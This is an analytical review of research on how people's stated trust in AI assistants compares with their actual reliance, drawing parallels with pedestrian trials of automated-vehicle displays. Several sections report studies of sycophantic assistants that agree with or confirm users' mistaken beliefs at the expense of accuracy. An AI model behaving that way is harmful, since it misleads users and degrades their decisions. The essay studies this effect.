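On questions the assistant got wrong, people who saw plain answers were almost twice as likely to answer incorrectly as people who had no assistant. One reason is that they relied less on their own web searches, which informed an estimated 19% of their answers, compared with 93% in the group without an assistant.

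The uncertain wording reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, even though it appeared at random. It presumably led some people to check, and those who checked could often tell which answers were wrong. But the gain in accuracy also depended on how often the assistant was wrong. If agreement changed by the same amounts with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, the first-person phrase would lower people's accuracy by about two percentage points and the impersonal phrase by about ten. Expressions of uncertainty would help much more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

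This experiment also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's accounts of whether they checked an answer. Across the three groups, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if a title matched it.

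The exact wording of an answer's opening can make a large difference to how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. The figures don't measure how much people said they trusted the answers.

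Expressed uncertainty may also encourage people to look at citations. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot in which people opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The pilot had six participants and collected no trust ratings, so it is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

### Explanations and sources

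Most assistants also give reasons for their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared these explanations with links to sources. Each of the 308 participants, told they were testing an assistant called Theta, saw eight prepared answers to factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they didn't learn whether they had been right.

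Participants rated how confident they were in their own final answer and how well Theta had justified its answer. Neither rating directly measures trust in Theta. In the table, participants' accuracy when Theta was right is the same as their agreement with Theta.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta was right** | | | | |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
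| Quality of justification (out of 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Agreement | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Theta was wrong** | | | | |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Quality of justification (out of 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Agreement | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations raised people's ratings of Theta's answers and their agreement with them, whether the answers were right or wrong. With an explanation, a wrong answer scored almost exactly the same for justification as a right one. The pulsing light had a similar effect, making people more willing to cross in front of both yielding and non-yielding vehicles.

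Sources had a different effect. When Theta was wrong, they raised confidence by half a point and the rating of its justification by more than a point, but agreement fell by ten percentage points. Ratings and reliance therefore moved in opposite directions, which the grid doesn't distinguish from moving in the same direction. The rise in confidence may not all be trust in Theta, because someone who opens a link, finds that Theta is wrong and rejects its answer has good reason to feel confident. The higher rating of Theta's justification is harder to explain this way.

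In two comparisons, only the ratings seem to have risen. When Theta was right, adding sources raised confidence by almost one point. Agreement also rose, from 67.2% to 73.4%, but the paper doesn't report that increase as significant. Its conclusion that sources promote reliance on right answers seems to rest on a significant difference between the effect of sources when Theta was right and when it was wrong. With about 300 answers of each type, a real increase of six points could easily fail to reach significance.

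In the other comparison, which covers wrong answers, confidence was 0.69 points higher with both features than with neither, while agreement was almost unchanged, at 76.9% against 78.2%. The paper doesn't test the difference in agreement, which has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, given the number of answers. Explanations alone increased agreement with wrong answers and sources alone reduced it, so the two effects may have cancelled out when people saw both, as opposite responses may have done with Tran and colleagues' linked vehicle displays.

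Participants' agreement with Theta's wrong answers overstates how much they relied on it. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer correctly, so many participants probably already held the wrong belief. This would explain why they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when Theta gave no explanation or sources. No group answered without an assistant, so the researchers could not measure how often people would have made the same mistakes alone.

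Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the assistant gave a wrong answer with sources, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Even after opening a source, people agreed with nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

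Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent wrong explanations. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

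Which feature works best depends on how often the assistant is right. When half of the answers from the assistant, Theta, were wrong, sources alone led to slightly higher overall accuracy than sources with an explanation (52.6% against 51.5%). If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had responded in the same way, sources with an explanation would have led to higher accuracy than sources alone (77.1% against 71.3%).

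### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is a general warning that the assistant can be wrong and that users should check its answers. It usually looks the same on every answer, so it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A vehicle's steady status light has the same limitation.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three designs: a disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and guidance from which users had to work out the answer themselves. A comparison group saw ordinary advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They could earn a bonus for good answers.

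People answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. This design measures reliance better than a simple count of agreement, because it separates people who changed their minds from those who already had the same answer as GPT-4o. Answering alone first may also make people more careful than they would be if they started by asking an assistant.

Bo and colleagues found that the three designs reduced over-reliance but also tended to reduce reliance on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. There it also made people's confidence better match the quality of their decisions when they followed the advice. The logic task had just two questions, so this result may not extend to other questions.

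Participants' confidence was generally a poor guide to how well they had handled the advice, rising more after they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on it than after they made the right one. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance of the three designs but worsened people's opinions of the advice, which is closer to the opposite of reassurance.

### How often ratings rose alone

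None of these experiments clearly shows stated trust rising while reliance stays the same. The two closest cases come from the 2025 experiment with Theta, and both involve confidence and judgements of the answer's quality.

| Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: citations | Trust rose | Reliance not measured | Top row, column unknown |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024: first-person uncertainty | Confidence in answers fell, belief in trustworthiness did not | Agreement fell | Both changed, or behaviour only, depending on the rating |
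| Kim and colleagues, 2024: impersonal uncertainty | No significant change | No significant change | Neither changed |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025: explanation | Confidence rose | Agreement rose | Both changed |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025: sources on right answers | Confidence rose | Agreement rose, not reported as significant | Ratings only, but uncertain |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025: sources on wrong answers | Confidence rose | Agreement fell | Both changed, in opposite directions |
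| Kim and colleagues, 2025: explanation and sources on right answers | Confidence rose | Agreement rose | Both changed |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025: explanation and sources on wrong answers | Confidence rose | Agreement almost unchanged | Ratings only, but untested |
| Bo and colleagues: disclaimer | Confidence fitted decisions better on the logic task | Over-reliance fell | Behaviour changed, row depends on the task |

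The fourth row covers explanations given with both right and wrong answers. Impersonal uncertainty is in the bottom right cell because the table compares groups of people. Within the group that saw it, people were significantly less confident in the hedged answers than in the others, and agreed with them less often.

The assistants in the four main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are considerably more capable. People may come to check an assistant less when it is nearly always right. The pedestrians at Leeds had time to get used to an accurate light before it failed. Participants in the two Kim experiments, however, could get a wrong answer on the first question, and those who used Theta got no feedback to help them learn how reliable it was. The experiments therefore show how people respond to occasional signals from an unfamiliar assistant, and people may treat one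 they have used every day for a year differently.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

Records of real conversations cover more ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of messages, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats with several assistants and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release. The most recent conversations were from October 2025.

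A language model classified each user's reply as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or proposing a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either). In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these.

The assistants often claimed outside support without giving the user a link to open. Of the answers with something to check, 31.9% referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure may be too high, since a small manual audit found that about a third of the detected references were false positives. The second may understate how often users saw sources, since some assistants display them in ways that the released records don't preserve.

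The next table shows which features of an answer went with more checking. A value of 1.10 means that checking was 10% more likely, relative to accepting, when the answer had that feature. The figures are adjusted for topic, answer length and position in the conversation. Those for web addresses come from a simpler model.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
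| Refers to an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggests verifying or asks for confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refuses to answer, at least in part | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Only expressed uncertainty favoured checking over challenging by a statistically significant margin. The difference was small overall but larger when people wanted technical help. In those cases, answers that expressed uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86).

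Answers with a web address drew more scrutiny than others. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that citations raise trust, because a person who already doubts an assistant is more likely to ask for a source, receive a link and go on asking questions. The link would then be a result of the doubt. The analysis found only associations, so it can't establish whether the link or the doubt came first.

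Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Conversations in which users asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) were more likely to fall in this group than those in which they asked for help with writing (5.2%). This may be because people have more reason to dispute code that doesn't run than a paragraph they can edit themselves.

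Biswas and Lin emphasize that these records don't show private trust. No one rated the answers, and the data don't include clicks on links or searches in another window. A user who moves on to the next question counts as accepting the answer, even if they verified it elsewhere or decided to ignore it. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" may trust the assistant enough to believe its second reply. The analysis also leaves out every answer that received no reply, so it can't distinguish a user who lost trust and closed the window from one who left with what they needed.

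## Reported trust compared with actual reliance among users of AI assistants

Several studies cover both users' trust and their behaviour, unlike the conversation records that Biswas and Lin analysed. In some, trust differed but decisions stayed much the same, as with a few of the vehicle displays. In others, people kept using an assistant they said they didn't trust.

### Flattering assistants

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) was an early test of how this affects trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. For each question they gave a first answer, consulted a language model and then gave a final answer. Half of them used ordinary ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with whatever the user believed.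 Everyone had to use the model for the first question, but after that they could keep using it if they found it trustworthy and useful, or answer alone.

Carro measured perceived trust with an eight-item questionnaire before and after the task. Demonstrated trust meant asking the model the question and giving its answer as one's own. Of the 50 people using ordinary ChatGPT, 47 did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 using the flattering version. Perceived trust rose in the ordinary group and fell in the flattered group, though no item in the flattered group changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. The two measures therefore agreed, so the experiment belongs in the top left cell of the grid. Users were also right to trust the flattering model less, since a model that repeats a user's guess is no more accurate than the guess.

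The two measures agree less closely within the flattered group. Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among flattered users, perceived trust fell significantly in those who learned the answers (p = 0.002) but not in the others (p = 0.26). According to the abstract, however, flattery lowered trust whether or not people could verify the model's output.

Of the flattered users who never learned the answers, 16 used and followed the model on all three questions. Fifteen of those 16 said afterwards that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. The model agreed with each person's first answer, so anyone who consulted it and then kept that answer counted as having followed it. These 15 people chose to consult a model they thought poor, but they may have given its replies no weight, so their behaviour may not show reliance without trust.

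Carro also rejected 70 of 170 participants, either because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the flattering model had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing. The second reason applied only to the group using the flattering model, so the rejections may have made the two groups differ in other ways.

People can find flattery harder to spot when the task is more complicated. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to debug two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other usually corrected them. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly above zero.

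The students' ratings of the chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, enjoyment or reliability. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreeableness. Some of the others blamed their worse results on how they had phrased their questions.

Bo and colleagues also coded how the students used the advice. Students relied on both chatbots about equally often (p = 0.83), but over-reliance accounted for 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. Part of that gap comes from the definition of over-reliance, which required a student to raise a misconception, the chatbot to confirm it and the student to act on it. A chatbot that corrects misconceptions can hardly produce such an episode. So the students seem to have been equally willing to act on either chatbot's advice, and the agreeable one gave them worse advice. Their trust in the agreeable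 chatbot was less well calibrated because it was less reliable and they didn't trust it less. With only 24 students, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested flattery on matters of opinion. They had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same assistant. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter the user mildly and one to flatter the user strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

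People trusted the accuracy-first version significantly less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5), while trust in the flattering versions did not differ significantly from trust in the ordinary one. But in a separate test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was the one that most often still gave the right answer at the end. It did so 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly flattering one.

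According to the abstract, people changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. But compared with the ordinary assistant, the accuracy-first version moved people towards disagreeing with the proposal (p = 0.002). People also lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% with the ordinary version. Opinions and confidence therefore changed, as well as trust. Opinion ratings are self-reports, as trust ratings are, so this part of the experiment compares two things that people said.

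In a second experiment, 198 other people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

Flattery lowered trust in Carro's experiment, but in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people reported more trust in a sycophantic model and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The experiment did not track whether they did. The topic may explain the difference in trust. This experiment dealt with conflicts between people, where users may have no correct answer to compare with the model's, whereas half of Carro's participants learned the correct answers.

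### A more trusted adviser and similar donations

The closest match to people being reassured without changing their behaviour is an experiment on charitable giving. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some had no adviser.

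People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing, but their donations did not differ significantly. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The reported statistics are compatible with average donations being anywhere from about £8 lower to about £3 higher with ChatGPT than with a human adviser.

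The decision involved real money, so it measures behaviour better than an opinion rating does. It is still a weak test of whether people relied more on the adviser they trusted more, because people who fully followed either adviser would have given about the same amount. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90. ChatGPT also affirmed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who followed that advice would not have changed their plans.

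Trials with an accurate vehicle display have the same problem, but failure trials avoid it. For donations, the equivalent of a failure trial would be an adviser who argued for an amount far from what people had in mind. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly for its own decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it might have been such an adviser, but in conversation it adapted to the person instead.

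The human advisers and ChatGPT also differed in more than their labels. The human advisers were other participants, who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. An analysis of the conversations confirmed that ChatGPT gave more facts and reasons, which may be why people rated it as more trustworthy.

Trust can also fall without a detectable change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets out the claims and evidence behind a language model's answers to questions about research papers. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a simpler one. They reported significantly less trust in the model with the detailed interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on its answers did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.31).

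One explanation in the paper is that seeing the details made people doubt the model, while the openness of the interface reassured them about the system as a whole. If so, the questionnaire measured trust in the system, but reliance depended on trust in the model. The interface may also have had opposite effects on different people. In addition, an experiment with 26 people could easily miss a small change in reliance.

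### Assistants that adopt a user's way of speaking

Designers sometimes make assistants sound more like their users to win trust. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as how many rings a woman was wearing. The assistant used standard American English for one video and the participant's own way of speaking for the other.

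Participants saw only an opening phrase from the assistant, such as "I believe it's…", without the answer itself, and chose whether to use the assistant's answer or work it out themselves. They could not judge whether the answer was plausible, so their choice depended on the assistant's wording. The paper's results are based on these choices (behavioural reliance), not on how much people think they relied on an assistant (self-reported reliance).

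The main analysis covers the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 speakers of Queer slang who noticed the intended difference in language.

| Effect of using the participant's way of speaking | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | Fell from 72.0% to 68.4% (p = 0.033) | Fell from 71.2% to 68.7% (p = 0.085) |
| Trust | Fell | No significant change |
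| Satisfaction | Fell | No significant change |
| Frustration | Rose | Rose |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant change | Rose |
| Share who preferred standard English | 70% | 50% |

Speakers of African American English trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it used their dialect. The drop in reliance was small, about one suggestion in every 28. Some called the assistant's language unnatural or disrespectful, and one objected to such an AI "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

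The abstract also reports that speakers of Queer slang relied more on the standard assistant, but that difference was not significant. It would be equally wrong to conclude that the slang affected reliance in only one group. Reliance dropped by 3.5 percentage points in one group and 2.5 in the other, and drops that similar can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance. The groups differed more clearly in their trust ratings.

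For speakers of Queer slang, the result's place in the grid depends on which ratings count as trust. The assistant's use of the slang did not significantly change their trust or reliance, which puts the result in the bottom right cell. But the slang made the assistant feel more like a social presence, and many participants described it as fun. If that warmth counts as a form of trust, then trust ratings rose while reliance stayed about the same.

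*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found a similar gap between liking to talk to an assistant and trusting it with something of value. People sent more messages to assistants with a more humanlike design. But in a trust game, where they chose how many of 100 points to hand over to the AI, those with the most humanlike assistant handed over almost exactly as many as those with the least humanlike one (p = 0.97). The sample of roughly 1,200 people makes an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. The averages may hide differences between countries, since the paper reports that humanlike design increased trust in some populations.

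### Agents whose plans users can change

An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so relying on one can mean letting it act without stepping in. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a simulated agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or override the agent's actions, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

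Involving people in this way did not significantly change their trust on a questionnaire, nor did it help them tell good plans from bad ones. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers compared their answers with the plan's actual quality. The trust figures in the table are calculated from the 127 people who could not edit plans, so everyone judged the same plans.

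| Task | Agent's original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip planning | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

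On average, 87% of people trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the sound ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution, meaning it barely distinguished good plans from bad. The results show people trusting plans they shouldn't have, although the abstract's warning that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible sounds like a warning about undertrust.

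User involvement improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The original currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless a user split the step. In trip planning the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and users who could correct its actions sometimes caught this. But users who could edit plans made the three sound plans worse on average. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct with no user involvement and 56% with involvement in both stages.

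The only direct evidence of reliance is how often participants stepped in. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could correct actions, 114 did so at least once. The other participants had no way to step in, so the experiment can't show whether involvement made people rely on the agent more or less. It does show that people who trust an agent may still change what it does, and that their changes aren't always improvements.

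Confidence showed a different pattern from trust. People who could edit plans were less confident in the planning, and people who could correct actions were less confident in the execution. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in current agents. Users of an agent that rarely makes mistakes would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to spoil a sound plan.

### Using an assistant without trusting it

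Someone can have little trust in an assistant and still use it all the time. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern among eight graduate students in computer science.

In sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems while thinking aloud. Some explanations were wrong. The researchers first hid who had written each explanation, then showed either the true labels or swapped ones. They also interviewed the students about where they go for help.

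The students trusted teaching assistants for their knowledge and experience but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They doubted AI because it makes things up and is weak at mathematics, but used it because it was always available and wouldn't judge them. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Another, who called AI terrible at maths, said it was the only option at two in the morning.

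Interviews like these are good for finding reasons that a questionnaire might leave out, such as embarrassment, but eight students from one field are too few to show how common those reasons are. The researchers also didn't observe how often the students used AI or asked a teaching assistant for help, so the high reliance on AI is self-reported. Thinking aloud shows more closely how someone judges an explanation, but choosing between two explanations in a study is different from deciding where to get help when stuck on homework.

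Pal and colleagues conclude that epistemic judgements shape trust while social factors drive reliance. The interviews make this plausible but don't rule out a simpler explanation. The student who admitted to overusing AI also mentioned being able to check its answers in private. Using a source one doubts and then checking it is a sensible response to low trust, and it becomes overreliance only if the user doesn't check.

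Surveys suggest that people often don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. This figure is also self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check, as participants did in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

The 66% figure is evidence that employees use AI output without checking it, but not that they use it without trusting it. Many of them may skip the check because they trust the output, and others may skip it on small tasks because a mistake would matter little. To find use without trust, a survey would have to ask the same people about their use and their trust, ideally for a particular task, since someone might trust an assistant to tidy up an email but not to add up a budget.

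### Both patterns appear, with weaker evidence for use without trust

Studies of AI assistants show both the vehicle pattern and its reverse, though no single study is strong evidence for either. The donation experiment is the best example of higher trust with similar behaviour, but its advisers gave people little reason to act differently. The debugging experiment comes closest to the bottom left cell, because students' ratings stayed the same while the quality of their reliance got worse.

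| Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro: flattering model | Trust fell | Fewer people used and followed it throughout | Both changed |
| Bo and colleagues, 2025: agreeable chatbot | No significant change in reliability ratings | Relied as often, but on worse advice | Behaviour only, if over-reliance is the measure |
| Naveed and Fain: accuracy-first assistant | Trust fell | Opinions changed as often, but in a different direction | Depends on the measure |
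| Maier and colleagues: AI instead of a human adviser | Trust was higher | Donations did not differ significantly | Ratings only, with similar advice |
| *PaperTrail*: detailed evidence | Trust fell | No significant change | Ratings only, but downwards |
| Basoah and colleagues: African American English | Trust fell | Accepted fewer suggestions | Both changed |
| Basoah and colleagues: Queer slang | No significant change in trust | No significant change | Neither changed, if trust is the rating |
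| He and colleagues: involvement in planning and execution | No significant change in trust | Not comparable between groups | Bottom row, column unknown |

The eight students can't be placed in the grid, because nobody added a signal to their assistant and measured what changed. Their low trust and heavy use could both stay constant for years, and they might still respond to a new signal in any of the four ways. For example, a citation could make them trust AI more without making them use it more, if they already turn to it whenever they are stuck.

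## Why ratings and behaviour may come apart

Ratings may rise while behaviour stays the same because people felt reassured but acted as they would have anyway. Problems of measurement can produce the same result. The rating may have captured something other than trust, the recorded behaviour may itself have been a report of feeling, or the study may have been too small to detect a change in what people did. If none of these applies, trust may have risen while something else, such as the car's braking, determined what people did.

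### What a trust rating picks up

Participants often guess what a study is about, and many want to be helpful. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. It is a risk in experiments on external displays because the same person usually meets a car with and without a light and answers the same questions each time, so they can easily tell that the researchers are interested in the light. Giving the car with the light an extra point carries no risk, whereas stepping out sooner in front of a moving car can feel risky even in a simulator. A demand effect could therefore raise ratings without changing crossing times.

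The results for steady lights are some evidence that people did not simply give higher ratings to any new light. Steady bands had almost no effect on ratings in the 2021 virtual-reality experiment, and one rating fell in Braunschweig. Still, participants in both experiments knew which band signalled yielding, so they could have guessed which design the researchers expected to do well. Demand effects are less likely in Ding and colleagues' experiment on citations, because people who saw citations did not also see a version without them.

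Researchers can also hide what they are studying. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people in virtual-reality headsets to carry numbered balls across a street, so that crossing seemed incidental to the task. This protects the crossing data better than the ratings, because participants still answered questions about their trust in the cars after each condition.

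Even an honest rating can miss a change in trust if the scale has no room left, as with the Jeep in Orbassano. It can also measure a related opinion, such as whether the display is clear or appealing. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, showed 60 people videos of an approaching car and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how clear its message was. When the car did not yield, a flashing display raised the average rating from about 5.8 to 7.4 but didn't significantly change when people decided to cross. The display's message was that the car would not stop, so someone could find it very clear, trust the car no more than before and sensibly keep waiting.

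### An early warning about trust ratings

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against judging AI systems by how much people say they trust them. In the main experiment, people looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer.

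Of the 102 participants, 65 received explanations with the recommendations. In one half of the session the AI listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and in the other half it showed four plates it classed as similar.

| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

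Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but were worse at spotting its mistakes. They conclude that trust ratings may not predict how well people perform with an AI.

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People therefore agreed with 52% of the wrong recommendations with ingredient lists and 37% of those with similar plates. They relied more on the AI when they trusted it more, which puts the result in the top left cell of the grid. The experiment is good evidence that higher trust can go with worse decisions, but it isn't an example of trust rising without reliance.

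A second experiment shows a weakness in the ratings themselves, which depend on what people are doing when they give them. In it, 183 people saw nearly the same explanations but predicted what the AI would decide instead of judging the meals themselves. They rated their trust in the AI higher when it showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40), which reversed the order found in the first experiment.

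Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, and they preferred the easier kind. People judging meals could skip it and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 other people to judge meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through an explanation may have made them examine it more closely.

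External displays may have the same problem. Someone watching a video to rate a light band will look at it more closely than someone hurrying across a street, so the trust they report may not apply on the street. Thinking aloud may also have made the students in Pal and colleagues' study examine explanations more closely than usual.

### Buttons that record a feeling

Crossing experiments often replace walking with something safer, such as pressing a button. In one virtual-reality experiment, 28 people were asked to hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Cars approached at 50 km/h showing front brake lights, a moving bar of light, a smiley, the word "WALK" or no display.

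| | No display | With a display |
|---|---|---|
| Time the button was down, yielding car | 65.3% | 74.0% to 76.2% |
| Time the button was down, non-yielding car | 18.9% | 16.7% to 20.1% |

All four displays significantly increased the time that people pressed the button for yielding cars, by about 0.8 seconds over the 8.4 seconds that the researchers analysed. The difference was larger at particular moments. When the car was 20 metres away, between 11 and 20 of the 28 people were pressing the button if the display had changed earlier, compared with between one and five if there was no display or it had only just changed.

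The experiment's conclusion that more pedestrians would cross ahead of an automated vehicle with a display is a forecast, because nobody crossed during the experiment. Participants were asked how they felt, so their button presses are closer to a continuous rating of perceived safety than to a measure of reliance. If so, the displays belong in the top row of the grid, but their column is unknown.

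The distinction matters when a car does not yield. About half of the participants were holding the button when such a car was 50 metres away, and everyone released it as the car came closer. Releasing a button takes no time and has no consequences, but a pedestrian who had stepped out at 50 metres would have had 3.6 seconds to get out of the car's path.

A person can also feel safe to cross but wait, perhaps because they want the car to stop completely first. Others feel unsafe but cross because they are late. The button can't record either case, but it can track how feelings change as a car approaches, whereas a single crossing shows only one decision.

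Several other results depend on similar measures. People raised an arm in Orbassano, held down a button in Joisten and colleagues' experiment, and pressed a key in Lyu and colleagues' experiment when they believed it was safe to cross. If such a response agrees with a safety rating, people may simply have answered two versions of the same question consistently. Walking across the road, as people did in Braunschweig and at Leeds, is better evidence of reliance.

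Studies of AI assistants can mismeasure reliance by counting all agreement with the assistant as reliance. Users who already held the assistant's view would agree with it anyway, so agreement may barely change when trust does. Recording users' own answers first, as Bo, Wan and Anderson did, helps researchers separate reliance from prior agreement.

### How small studies miss real changes

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Suppose 20 people each cross in front of a car with and without a display, and the researchers use the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The study has 80% power only if the average change is at least 0.66 times the standard deviation of the change across people.

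If that standard deviation is 1 second, the display has to save people about 0.66 seconds for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. If the real saving were 0.4 seconds, about 60% of such studies would report no significant effect on crossing, even though the display worked. A study would need about 52 people to detect a 0.4-second saving with 80% power.

Savings of this size are realistic, since the light at Leeds saved late crossers about 0.4 seconds by day. Having each person cross many times can help, because averaging reduces the chance variation in individual crossings. The Leeds experiment used repeated crossings, unlike the Jeep trial in Orbassano.

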